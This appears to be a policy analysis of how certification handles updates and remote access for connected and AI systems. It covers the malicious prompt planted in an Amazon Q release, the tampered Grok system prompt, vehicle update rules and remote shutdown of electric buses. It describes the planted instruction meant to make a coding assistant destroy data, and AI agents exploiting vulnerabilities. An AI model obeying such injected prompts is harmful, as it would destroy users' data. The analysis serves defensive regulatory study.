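In July 2025, an attacker got a malicious prompt into an official release of the Amazon Q Developer extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. The extension, an AI coding assistant, had nearly a million installations. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* dates the attacker's change to 13 July. According to CyberInsider, the prompt looked like a system maintenance instruction but was meant to make the assistant destroy data. Amazon released it on 17 July in version 1.84.0, with a valid signature, and replaced that version two days later.

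According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an access token (a digital pass) in its build system had inappropriate permissions. An attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository. The release process automatically included that code, so the attacker did not need Amazon's signing key.

In a second bulletin, AWS (2025) described how an attacker could get such a token. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and Amazon's build service could run the proposed code automatically to test it. That code could then read the token from the build machine's memory.

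A programming mistake by the attacker, rather than any Amazon safeguard, prevented damage on users' machines. The injected code ran when a user started the extension, but an error kept it from calling the AI tool, according to the public vulnerability record reproduced in stack.watch's *Amazon Q Developer VS Code Extension Code Injection in v1.84.0* (2025). AWS said, less precisely, that the malicious code "was unsuccessful in executing".

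The token should not have had permission to change the code, and Amazon should have reviewed the change before releasing it. AWS now advises customers not to automatically build code changes proposed by strangers, and to remove write permissions unless they are absolutely necessary. TUF would not have helped by itself, because Amazon's own release process had approved the package. Requiring two signatures would have helped only if the signers had looked at the changes.

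None of the certification rules described so far would have required these safeguards in July 2025. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties had not yet taken effect, and a general coding assistant is not on its list of sensitive uses. ETSI's EN 304 223 covers supply-chain security, but it came out months later and is voluntary. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require protection against tampering, which an examiner could reasonably apply to the build system. But the maker of an ordinary coding tool will usually be able to assess its own product, so an outsider might never see the token's permissions.

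The security firm Wiz later discovered another weakness in how AWS built its open-source software and described it in *CodeBreach*. An outside examiner might have found this one too. AWS (2026) reported in January that it had replaced credentials and checked all its other open-source repositories for the same kind of mistake.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

Early on 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about unrelated subjects, such as baseball salaries. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). The company did not say what happened to the staff involved.

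xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but somebody had got around it, according to the company's statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The missing safeguard was therefore a technical barrier. If the server had accepted a new prompt only with the signatures of its author and a reviewer, one employee could not have changed it alone. xAI had also had a warning. In February, a co-founder had blamed an employee for an unapproved change that made Grok briefly ignore sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

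No certification rule described so far would clearly have required such a barrier. A general chatbot is not on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, and Article 15 deals with attacks by unauthorised third parties, and an employee probably doesn't count as one. An auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 might have asked how xAI approved changes to prompts. But the company could have shown the auditor a written review process, and the auditor would have found the weakness only by asking someone to try to bypass it.

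After the May incident, xAI promised to add checks, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. xAI said it hoped this would strengthen trust in Grok (IT-Online). In July, the bot posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed a code update made on the 7th (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

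The software developer Simon Willison noticed that some of the prompt text xAI blamed for those messages was missing from the published history. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and he urged it to publish each new one automatically. That would let outsiders compare the prompt with Grok's behaviour, although they would see a bad change only after it took effect.

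## When does a changed system need a new certificate?

A properly signed update can still leave a car different from the one the authority tested. The update might correct a spelling mistake on the dashboard, or it might lengthen the stopping distance. Examining every change would delay urgent repairs, but without any new examinations the certificate would soon no longer match the cars people own. Regulators therefore set a threshold, and the maker usually decides first whether a change crosses it.

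### How a car keeps its approval through an update

UN Regulation 156, the companion to Regulation 155, covers software updates. Its original text, reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, applies to cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit them. All new vehicle types in the EU have had to comply since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from VCA, the UK's approval authority.

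The process begins with an audit of the maker's software update management system, which covers how it prepares, records and sends updates. The maker has to show that it can identify every version of the software in an approved system, work out which other systems an update might disturb, and find the vehicles that need the update. It must also protect updates against tampering. According to RDW's *Software updates*, the Dutch authority issues a certificate for at most three years and keeps checking the maker during that time. Under the original text, vehicles keep their approval if this certificate expires, whereas Regulation 155 allows the authority to withdraw the approval.

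The software also has an identification number, called an RXSWIN, where X stands for the number of a UN regulation. RX79SWIN, for example, identifies the software behind a car's approval for steering, which falls under Regulation 79. The maker keeps a register of the software versions that each number covers, with a digital fingerprint or similar check for each version. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port or, if the car doesn't store it, read the software versions instead.

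The number changes only when new software leads to an extended or new approval, so a car can receive ten bug fixes and keep the same number. An inspector also needs the register to check that the software is genuine. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan asked in September 2026 whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval should have access to the register. Without access, a foreign inspector could read the number but could not check the software files it covers.

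The most important step is the maker's own check on whether an update affects an approval. ICAT's *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024) explains this check for India's equivalent of the regulation, using text from the UN working group. For every update, the maker assesses whether it will directly or indirectly affect an approved system, and records the answer with its reasons. If the update will have no effect, the maker can send it without contacting the authority. If it may have one, the maker must first obtain an extension or a new approval. The authority later audits a sample of the records to check the maker's decisions.

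ICAT interprets "affect" narrowly. The maker should consider whether the update could change the result of the approval test under the original test conditions. Suppose a car with a new pedestrian-recognition model brakes as well as before for a dummy on a dry test track, but worse for a person with an umbrella at dusk. The test result would stay the same. The maker would have to record any function that the update alters, but the authority might never see the record unless it was in the sample.

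Routine updates can get even less attention. If a maker regularly sends new map data in the same format, and the map system needs no approval, ICAT suggests that one record could cover the whole series. This saves a lot of paperwork, but the same record would also cover a map with a false road closure.

Finally, a car must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state if an update fails. It may start an update only if it has enough power to finish, and if driving during installation would be unsafe, the maker must prevent it. Owners must be able to find out beforehand what the update changes, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable meanwhile, and afterwards whether it worked. ICAT notes that the duty to inform users does not include a duty to get their consent.

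### The 01 series and China's GB 44496

The identification number was optional in the original regulation, but the 01 series of amendments makes it compulsory. The World Forum adopted the amendments in November 2025 with no votes against, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). Every approval that a maker assesses when preparing updates will need its own number, unless the maker plans no updates for that system, according to a working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Certificates for management systems must also state which series they cover, because the new requirements may force makers to change their processes (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*).

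The change affects the UN's other vehicle regulations, since the software identification numbers refer to approvals for systems such as brakes and steering. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to add software identification to about a dozen of these regulations. The plan would also let makers apply for one approval for cars already on the road and another for new ones. That would help a maker that starts fitting a different camera but still has to update the older cars.

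OICA, the international carmakers' association, doubts the additions are worthwhile and warns that the regulations could refer to one another in a circle (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026)). Japan has asked whether carmakers may send any updates that affect an approval under regulations without the new provisions. On 20 November 2026, Japan was still proposing changes to how a car's software versions should be linked to the number.

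China's national standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496, has been mandatory for new vehicle types since January 2026. Like Regulation 156, it requires an update management system, but it adds test methods for the vehicle and stronger protections for its users. For example, the owner must confirm an over-the-air update before the car installs it, and people inside must be able to unlock the doors during installation. These rules reduce the danger from a badly timed update, but the owner has no way to judge a new driving model before confirming it.

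### What counts as a substantial modification

EU product laws use the term *substantial modification* for a change large enough to require a new conformity assessment. The laws that matter most for connected AI define it differently.

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A tool assessed for sorting job applications would have a new purpose if its provider adapted it to choose staff for redundancy. A new version that followed instructions hidden in a CV would affect compliance with the Act's cybersecurity requirements.

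Many cases will be less clear. Suppose a new version is slightly less accurate than the old one but still more accurate than the provider declared. The provider could argue that compliance is unaffected, while an authority could reply that nobody can know this without repeating the tests, including those for resistance to attacks.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a change made after sale is substantial if it affects compliance with the Act's security requirements for products or alters the product's intended purpose. The definition makes no exception for planned changes. According to the preamble, a security update is not substantial if it reduces risk and leaves the intended purpose unchanged. If such updates counted, makers might postpone repairs to avoid a new assessment.

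Both laws also make a company responsible for substantial modifications it makes to another company's product. A restaurant chain that retrained its delivery robots to obey a wider range of strangers could take on the maker's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act.

The delivery robot also falls under the Machinery Regulation, which has a much narrower test. An unplanned change is substantial only if it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and addressing it requires either new protective devices that require changes to the safety control system or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. This definition suits a factory that puts a stronger motor in a press, but fits poorly with a software change that makes a robot easier to deceive.

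### The FDA's plan for future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including AI software that reads scans. Makers of such software often want to retrain it, and each significant change could require a new submission to the agency. Since a 2022 change in the law, a maker can instead include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without applying again.

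According to the FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, a plan has three parts. Take a program that flags suspected strokes on brain scans:

- The description of modifications states what may change. The maker might plan to retrain the model on images from newer scanners.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update. It includes the performance that the new version must reach.
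- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

If the retrained model misses the required performance, the maker cannot release it under the plan. The maker also cannot use the plan to turn a stroke detector into a tumour detector, because the device must keep its intended use.

The AI Act's exception for planned changes is based on a similar idea, but the FDA reviews the plan, while a provider of a hiring system in the EU assesses its own product and so decides whether its own plan is good enough. Neither approach guarantees that anyone will test a new version against attackers. A plan for the stroke program could require the maker to repeat a set of attacks on each version, but a plan that measured only accuracy would allow a model that was more accurate and easier to fool.

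### A patch, a retrained model and a new prompt

The same kinds of change occur across products, and the table shows how each set of rules would treat them in a product it covers. No single product is subject to all of these rules. Cars and medical devices, for instance, are outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

| Change | UN Regulation 156 | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
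| Security patch | No contact with the authority unless the patch may affect an approval | Usually no new assessment | No new assessment if it reduces risk and keeps the purpose | Usually no new submission |
| Retrained perception model | Extension or new approval if it may affect an approval | No new assessment if the original one planned for it; otherwise it depends on the effect | New assessment if it affects security compliance or the purpose | No new submission if it follows an authorised plan; otherwise it depends on the effect |
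| New system prompt on the maker's server | Probably not an update | Same test as for the model | Same test as for the model, if the server counts as part of the product | Same test as for the model, if the prompt is part of the device |

The rules largely agree that a security patch doesn't need a new certificate, except possibly when it has side effects. For example, a patch might make the braking computer check every message and so delay its response. The car maker would then have to ask whether the delay could change the result of a braking test, and might need an extension to its approval before it could fix the vulnerability.

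The rules differ more over the retrained model. Suppose it recognises pedestrians better than its predecessor but is easier to mislead with a printed sign. An emergency-braking test contains no hostile signs, so the update might not affect the car's braking approval. The maker should reconsider the risk under Regulation 155, which has no pass mark for such attacks. Under the AI Act, the weakness could make the update count as a substantial change if it was unplanned. Under an FDA plan, the answer would depend on whether the protocol included attacks.

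The gap is widest for the system prompt. Regulation 156 defines an update as "a package used to upgrade software to a new version", and software as part of a vehicle's electronic control system. A new prompt stored in the car would probably count as an update, because the definition includes configuration changes. If the maker changes a prompt on its own server, the car installs nothing and its software numbers stay the same, but its assistant may behave differently a few seconds later. The two EU laws handle this better because their definitions do not depend on where the change is made.

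Changing the prompt on a delivery robot's server might not require a new assessment. Suppose the maker tells the robot to follow any notice that appears to come from the police. That would make the robot much easier to hijack, but it would not call for the protective devices or mechanical measures specified in the Machinery Regulation's test for a new assessment. The Cyber Resilience Act might apply if the maker accepts that a misleading notice is a cybersecurity problem.

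### When only the attackers change

All of these tests begin with a change to the product, but a product can also become less secure without changing, because attackers acquire better tools. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, July 2026) argues that this makes the Cyber Resilience Act's certificates unreliable. Its example is an internet camera that meets every requirement on the day of sale. A week later, an AI agent finds a previously unknown flaw, and the camera is open to attack although its maker has done nothing wrong.

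He identifies four unstated assumptions behind the law: that finding flaws takes scarce human skill, that a maker can know its product's exploitable flaws at the time of sale, that real attacks are rare enough to stand out, and that repairs can keep pace with discoveries. He thinks the law can still work if the first no longer holds. Makers would have more flaws to sort through, and authorities could judge whether the makers had set sensible priorities. If the other three no longer hold, he argues, a certificate can become false soon after it is issued, however carefully the maker follows the rules.

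His strongest figures are for the time between a flaw's publication and the first working attack on it. Across 3,549 pairs of flaws and attacks, the median fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. The sample contains only flaws for which somebody produced an attack, so it does not show that attackers exploit the typical flaw on the first day. The decline also began well before AI agents could do such work. It still supports his fourth point, that a maker that updates quarterly will often be too late.

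The paper's evidence about AI agents is more mixed. In a 2024 experiment it cites, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 publicly known flaws when it had their descriptions, but only 7% without them. In two tests closer to real conditions, agents solved up to 13% of the tasks in one and about 20% in the other. The second test covered 1,507 flaws, and its agents also found 34 that nobody had known about. Mayoral-Vilches argues that even a tool with a low success rate matters if it is cheap enough to run all the time.

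AI systems did much better in the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They identified 86% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code, and 18 real ones that nobody had known about. Until then, a maker could have sold a product containing one of those 18 as free of known exploitable flaws, which is very close to the situation Mayoral-Vilches describes.

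An examiner can't use these results to estimate how likely a particular robot is to be compromised. Finding a flaw in code is only the first step in an attack, and the attacker may still have to come within radio range or get past a defender. But GPT-4 is well behind the models on sale in late 2026, so the older percentages probably understate what agents can do now.

The law can respond more than Mayoral-Vilches suggests. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to keep handling vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, and authorities can act against a product that poses a significant risk even if it complies with the Act. A notified body that has examined a design must follow changes in the state of the art and decide whether they call for further investigation. Better attack tools could reasonably count as such a change. But most makers will assess their own products, and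 in those cases no outside body has a routine duty to reassess them.

### Continuous conformity and its price

*Certifying Ghosts* proposes replacing the one-off assessment with continuous conformity. An AI agent would keep attacking the product with current methods and report the flaws it found to another system or to people for repair. The certificate would then state that the product's defences were being kept up to date, instead of recording an assessment made at the time of sale. Mayoral-Vilches also wants regulators to publish a regularly updated description of what attackers can do, and to reopen assessments when attackers' capabilities change substantially.

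He reports tests of such a defence on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Hookii robotic lawn mower. Without it, an attacking agent achieved 79% of its objectives on the humanoid and 75% on the mower. With it, the agent achieved 14% and 8%, and never gained control of safety-critical functions. His company, Alias Robotics, again has a commercial interest, because it develops the AI tools used in these tests. The tests also added a firewall and other conventional protection along with the AI defender, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the AI.

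In *CERTIoT-6G*, Lempesis, Palmese and colleagues (2026) describe a more modest version, a service they built to check connected devices from inside a mobile network. It looks for unencrypted traffic and personal data, and tries attacks such as guessing passwords and replaying old commands. They tried it on a camera, a light and an environmental sensor. All three sent some data unencrypted, and the light accepted replayed commands.

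The prototype also shows two limits of continuous testing. Lempesis and colleagues cite earlier research in which ordinary security tools could automate only 52% to 70% of the network-attack tests for a common European standard, so people would still have to do the rest. Their flooding test also interrupted the camera and the light, although both recovered. An examiner could not safely do the same to a delivery robot on a road. The examiner would need to test a spare robot, which might not have the same software or history.

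The main objection to constant reassessment is cost. Suppose each review costs €30,000 and improvements in attack tools trigger four a year. A maker with 20,000 robots would pay €6 per robot a year, but one with 200 would pay €600. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that the burden would fall unevenly and hopes that cheap AI models running on the maker's own computers would reduce it. He also puts the cost of an AI agent's search for a hidden flaw at around $100 per attempt, so testing need not be expensive. But engineers still have to judge the findings, write a repair and check that it doesn't interfere with the robot's brakes.

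Reassessment can also delay the repairs it is meant to encourage. If attackers can use a flaw on the day it becomes public, a six-week review before each patch would leave every robot exposed for that long. Mayoral-Vilches notes that safety recertification already slows robot updates. His figures on how quickly attacks appear therefore support releasing patches without prior review as much as they support testing products more often. A sensible compromise would let a maker release a narrow security patch at once and have an examiner review it afterwards, but require a full review before any change that could affect physical safety.

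The EU already has a simpler arrangement for tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' working hours. When an approved model has a security weakness that requires action, the approval authority informs the European Commission. The Joint Research Centre's *Mandatory security software updates* then lists the vulnerable versions, their required replacements and the date after which the old software is no longer acceptable. This arrangement does not require continuous testing, but it works only once somebody has found the weakness. A tachograph is also a much simpler device than a robot with a language model.

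### Systems that keep learning after sale

Some systems change without receiving an update. A robot might adjust its model after each delivery, or save lessons from one street and use them on another. Regulation 156 barely covers such changes, because its definition of an update requires a package and a new version. A digital fingerprint doesn't help either, because it stops matching as soon as the system learns something.

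Under Article 43 of the AI Act, changes in a high-risk system that continues to learn are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documentation for the original assessment. An FDA plan can also cover updates that a device makes automatically. Both approaches work best when a provider can predict the direction of learning and measure the result. They could reasonably cover a stroke detector that adapts to a hospital's scanners, but not a general-purpose robot that writes new skills for itself, because the maker cannot list those skills beforehand.

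Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governable Individuals*, propose certifying what such a robot may do while letting its model change. The robot would carry a signed list of its purpose, its permissions, the bodies it may control and the people who may update it. A separate program would check the effect of every action the robot proposed and block any that the list didn't allow. The robot could learn a better grip by itself, for example, but would need the operator's signature to adopt a learned rule for ignoring its grip limits when uncertain.

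The researchers argue that training and testing the model cannot do this alone. Models they taught to refuse particular actions became more cautious in general but did not reliably learn the operator's specific rule. Their tests also failed to distinguish between two leading models, so an operator might not notice if a supplier replaced one with the other. The researchers disclose that they built the system used as their main example, and that the guarantee depends on the checking program correctly recognising what each action will do.

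That condition is hard to meet in a street, where "move forward one metre" may be harmless or may put the robot in front of a bicycle. The list also limits only what the robot is allowed to do. If the robot gradually became worse at recognising pedestrians, it would still comply with its unchanged signed list, and an examiner would have to test its driving again to detect the decline.

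## Should a certificate cover the maker's own remote access?

An owner who accepts over-the-air updates gives the maker a way to change the machine, and perhaps to switch it off. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, tested two of its electric buses to find out how far this access went. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter tested them inside a disused mine west of Oslo, where the rock blocked outside signals.

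The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates, but Yutong had direct access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. The connection ran over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card and reached the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the maker could in theory stop the bus or put it out of service.

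The test also found that the Yutong's cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures to anyone. Ruter said nobody could drive the buses remotely, according to Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). That headline goes further than Ruter's account, which describes a route to the power controls but does not mention anyone using it to stop a bus.

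The test also does not show that Chinese buses are riskier than European ones, because the two buses differed in age as well as origin. According to transport.no (2025), a new European bus would have contained many of the same components, including a SIM card for receiving updates.

A finding that received less attention was that a Chinese update platform used by Yutong and other companies had flaws, which the platform's provider has since fixed. Ruter does not explain what an intruder could have done with these flaws, but they show that a maker's access matters even to an owner who trusts the maker completely, because someone else may gain that access.

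Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said the buses have no physical connection between the communication unit and the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said that it installs updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions.

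Ruter and Yutong agree that nobody can steer the bus remotely. They disagree about remote access to the power supply, which matters because cutting the power would put the bus out of service. Both accounts could be literally true if the communication unit reaches the power controls through another computer. An independent examiner could probably settle this by tracing the connections and sending a harmless command to a parked bus.

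### What Norway, Denmark and the UK concluded

Ruter found a capability, which doesn't show that anyone has used it or plans to. In September 2025, Denmark's civil security agency, SAMSIK, told the transport company Movia that it knew of no case of anyone remotely disabling an electric bus. Its letter is in Københavns Kommune's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), a briefing for Copenhagen's city council. Norway's security service, PST, considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would directly attack their own country's vehicle brands.

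These assessments are reassuring about the present, but intentions can change before the buses are replaced. Movia's contracts can last up to 14 years, and it can't demand different buses during that time.

In August 2026, Norway's transport ministry concluded that the weakness affects modern buses in general, wherever they are made and whether or not they are electric (Samferdselsdepartementet, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse*, 2026). The ministry is more worried about dependence on a few suppliers. Countries without a security partnership with Norway, mainly China, supplied 65% of its new buses in 2025, up from almost none in 2018 (magyarbusz.info, *Norway moves to curb the rise of Chinese buses*, 2026). The Norwegian roads authority expects these countries' share of the whole fleet to reach about 60% by 2033 if nothing changes.

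The ministry wants to advise public buyers to get a substantial share of their buses from security partners and to spread orders among several makers. It did not propose a ban. The consultation ran until 19 November 2026.

In Denmark, Movia released an assessment by the consultancy EY on 16 September 2026. Movia said the assessment gave no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*. Yutong's documents met every software-update requirement, but EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence in the dispute between Ruter and Yutong over what the hardware can do. Movia still plans to ask for clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and incident reports. Later that month, Hemmer-Hansen (2026)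 reported in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* that many electric buses on Danish roads could be disabled over the internet.

The UK took longer to reach a public conclusion. RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research school, reports that the British investigation ended on 3 January 2026. But five days later, a minister told the House of Lords that his department was still looking into the matter, according to Westminster Brief. The transport secretary finally wrote to a parliamentary committee on 22 May.

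Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarises her answer that England has about 600 Yutong buses, or 2% of its fleet, and that the government considers the risk managed. The UK's approval authority found that the update procedures met the government's expectations, because staff install updates in a workshop rather than remotely. This finding covers how the buses are normally updated, but it does not by itself show that a bus would reject a command sent over the mobile network.

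### Why authorised access can pass certification

The draft standard prEN 18282 deals with "unauthorized third parties" or, in its definition of cybersecurity, "malicious third parties". Neither phrase fits the maker, because it is not a third party to its own product and usually has a valid key.

The CEN and CENELEC draft also includes the "unauthorized use of an asset" in its definition of an attack. An examiner could perhaps apply this to a maker that goes beyond what the owner has allowed, but would first need a record of what the owner had allowed. A general permission to "maintain the vehicle" would do little to show whether a particular use was authorized.

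Type-approved road vehicles are largely outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements, so UN Regulation 155 matters more for a bus. Its list of server threats includes abuse by the maker's own staff, and the maker has to minimise that risk. An auditor could therefore ask whether one engineer can disable a bus alone and who checks the records afterwards.

However, that entry concerns employees who act against the company's wishes. If management orders a shutdown, or a government forces it to order one, the engineer who sends the command isn't abusing any privileges. The command would have a valid signature, and every control could work as designed without stopping it. The approval authority also starts from the maker's own risk assessment, and a maker is unlikely to name itself as a threat there.

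SAMSIK advised Movia to consider who owns its suppliers, whether they can manipulate the product, and the laws in their home countries. It gave the example of China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. A vehicle test can perhaps measure a supplier's ability to manipulate the product, but not its ownership or the laws of its home country.

A bus like Ruter's can therefore hold valid approvals under Regulations 155 and 156, since neither treats the ability to update it remotely as a defect. The bus operator can't tell from these approvals whether the maker can also cut the power.

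### Excluding suppliers by country

The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, bars car technology that comes from companies with a sufficient link to China or Russia. It covers the hardware and software that connect a car to outside networks, and the software that drives an automated car. The software restrictions begin with model year 2027 and the hardware restrictions with model year 2030. Companies under Chinese or Russian control also may not sell new cars containing such technology in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build the cars there. The rule applies to passenger vehicles weighing up to about 4.5 tonnes, so it excludes city buses.

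The rule exempts software written before 17 March 2026, as long as no company with such a link maintains or alters it after that date. This is sensible because old code is less of a threat if nobody in the excluded country can change it.

A ban of this kind removes the access of a maker that a hostile government could compel. It doesn't help if someone steals the credentials of an American or European maker, or if that maker misuses its own access. Nationality can also be hard to determine. Ebusco, for example, is based in the Netherlands and has mainly European owners, but its buses are assembled in China from mostly Chinese components. An EU regulation lets public buyers favour buses by origin, but defines origin as where the last substantial processing took place. A Chinese company that finishes its buses in Europe could meet that test and keep the same remote access.

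The cost depends on how many suppliers remain. Movia estimated that choosing European electric buses would add 2.2% to 4.5% to its operators' costs. That would be about 75 million to 153 million kroner a year (roughly €10 million to €20 million), based on its 2024 total of 3.4 billion kroner. Only new contracts would be affected at first, and Movia expected those to cost an extra 13 million to 26 million kroner a year. Deliveries could also take longer. In 2024, some European buses entered service up to two months late in parts of Movia's area.

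Norway's milder proposal also has a drawback, because it would let public buyers choose diesel buses from partner countries if suitable electric ones from those countries were unavailable or much more expensive. The ministry says a Chinese diesel bus would not solve the problem, because the weakness comes from the bus's connected electronics.

Spreading orders among makers has a different benefit from a ban, which is that if one maker's server sends a shutdown command, the other makers' buses keep running. However, SAMSIK pointed out that a compromised component used in several models could still allow an attack on much of the fleet.

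### Approving and inspecting updates

An operator can keep a supplier but require it to get permission before changing anything. In Singapore, authorised staff install software on electric public buses by cable at the depot, and only after the Land Transport Authority has checked the update's purpose and approved it. The Ministry of Transport's *Maintenance, Performance Optimisation and Control Deactivations of Electric Public Bus Fleets* (2026) says the authority will also commission independent tests of the makers' assurances that they cannot send remote commands.

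Canberra's public transport operator also installs Yutong software itself. The ACT Legislative Assembly's *Answer to question on notice* (2025) states that nobody has ever enabled over-the-air updates on the operator's Yutong buses, which are a different model from the one in Europe. In Britain, the dealer Pelican controls Yutong's updates and has to visit the vehicle to install them, according to routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025).

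These arrangements can stop a maker from sending a hostile update to every bus overnight, and they give the operator time to try an update on one bus first. But an inspector who receives a finished package may not be able to tell everything it does. Norway's security authority warns that someone can hide a backdoor in a digital component and use it much later. Approval of updates also doesn't prevent the maker from using a shutdown function that is already in the bus, since that takes an ordinary command rather than an update.

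The main drawback of updating buses by cable is that repairs are slower. If a technician needs half an hour for each bus, updating England's 600 Yutongs would take 300 hours of work, plus the time to bring each bus in. Singapore's ministry accepts that prompt security fixes require wireless updates, and is studying how to introduce them safely. An operator that insists on a cable is protected against its supplier but remains exposed to outside attackers for longer.

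### Controlling the connection

Ruter chose to put a barrier between the bus and its maker. It is developing firewalls to keep control local, and a way to delay incoming signals so it can inspect updates before they reach the bus. This is fairly easy with Yutong's design because the bus's critical functions have only one outside connection. Ruter compares the bus's functions to those of a 2016 car and expects later models, with more driver assistance and automation, to be harder to isolate.

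A firewall can also block direct commands, which approving updates can't do. For example, it can let battery readings out and block all incoming messages to the power controls. But if the maker encrypts its messages and doesn't share the key, the firewall may be able to check only where a message comes from. It would then have to either block or allow everything from the maker. The operator also becomes responsible for the firewall itself, which an attacker can try to take over.

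Removing the SIM card would cut the bus's mobile link. Ruter decided against this because the bus would also have lost contact with other systems, according to a Guardian report quoted on Slashdot. A disconnected bus also sends no data that could reveal an attack, although Regulation 155 expects the maker to keep monitoring for attacks.

Norway's transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet, instructs the roads authority in *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18* (2026) to study whether buses can run without a network for long periods and what would happen if they did. The authority must also determine how far European rules allow Norway to impose such measures, and report by 1 February 2027. A certificate could support this option by stating in advance which functions a vehicle loses when its owner disconnects it and how long it remains safe to drive.

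### Certified disclosure of remote functions

Certification could also require a maker to list everything it can do to a vehicle remotely. For a bus, each entry might state the function, who can use it, whether it works while the bus is moving, and how the operator can refuse it or switch it off. "Diagnostics" would be too vague. "Read the battery temperature" and "disconnect the battery" would be separate entries, because an operator might allow the first and forbid the second.

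Some disclosure is already required. Makers applying for approval under Regulation 155 have to describe the vehicle's external interfaces to the authority, but not to the bus company. Singapore requires dealers to declare whether a vehicle can receive over-the-air updates, and makers need permission for significant changes to its safe operation or specifications. RSIS argues for legislation requiring carmakers to be more open about these systems rather than a ban, which it says would harm Singapore's trade. It also recommends tests like Ruter's on vehicles from different makers and countries.

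Disclosure doesn't prevent any action by itself, but it makes the other measures more precise. Someone configuring a firewall needs to know which commands to block, and someone drafting a contract needs to know which functions to forbid. Disclosure would also give an examiner a record for judging whether the maker has exceeded its permission.

A dishonest maker could leave a function off the list. To make an omission harder to hide, an examiner could trace every connection from the communication unit, record the vehicle's traffic and try commands that the maker says do not exist. These checks would not reliably expose a dormant function that needs a secret code. A certificate could truthfully state that the listed functions work as described and that the examiner found no others, but not that no others exist.

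The maker and the examiner would bear most of the expense. It should be much lower than the cost of replacing a supplier, though the list would need checking again whenever an update added a remote function. Of the four options, certified disclosure is probably the best starting point for a certificate, because it applies equally to makers from every country and a laboratory can at least partly test what the maker discloses. An operator that depends on its buses in a war would still have good reasons to add a firewall or spread its orders among several suppliers.

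### Required remote stops

Authorities sometimes want a machine to have the same function that worried people in Norway. Suppose a faulty update makes driverless taxis ignore red lights. The company could halt the whole fleet remotely within seconds, whereas sending somebody to each car might take all day. Police and firefighters may also need a remote way to keep driverless cars away from a fire or a shooting, since there is no driver to wave away.

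The objection is that a thief with the right credentials could use the stop just as well. A command that reaches every car is most useful when every car has the same fault, but its reach also makes it attractive to an attacker. RSIS points out that a hostile state might not have to use such a power, since threatening to stop a country's transport could be enough to influence its government. Stopping can also create a new danger, such as when a car halts on a level crossing or in front of a fire station.

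California's Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law whose main requirements apply from July 2026, addresses part of this problem. Emergency officials can send a driverless-car company an electronic message marking out an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The company must also provide a telephone line for emergency officials and a voice link in each car.

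The message goes to the company, not the cars, so police and fire departments don't need credentials that control the vehicles. This is an important safeguard, because a password held by hundreds of agencies would be hard to protect. Someone impersonating a fire chief could clear a district of driverless taxis, which might help a criminal, but couldn't use the message to choose where each car went. An intruder in the company's dispatch system could do much more. The company would probably have that system even without the law, since it needs one to run the fleet.

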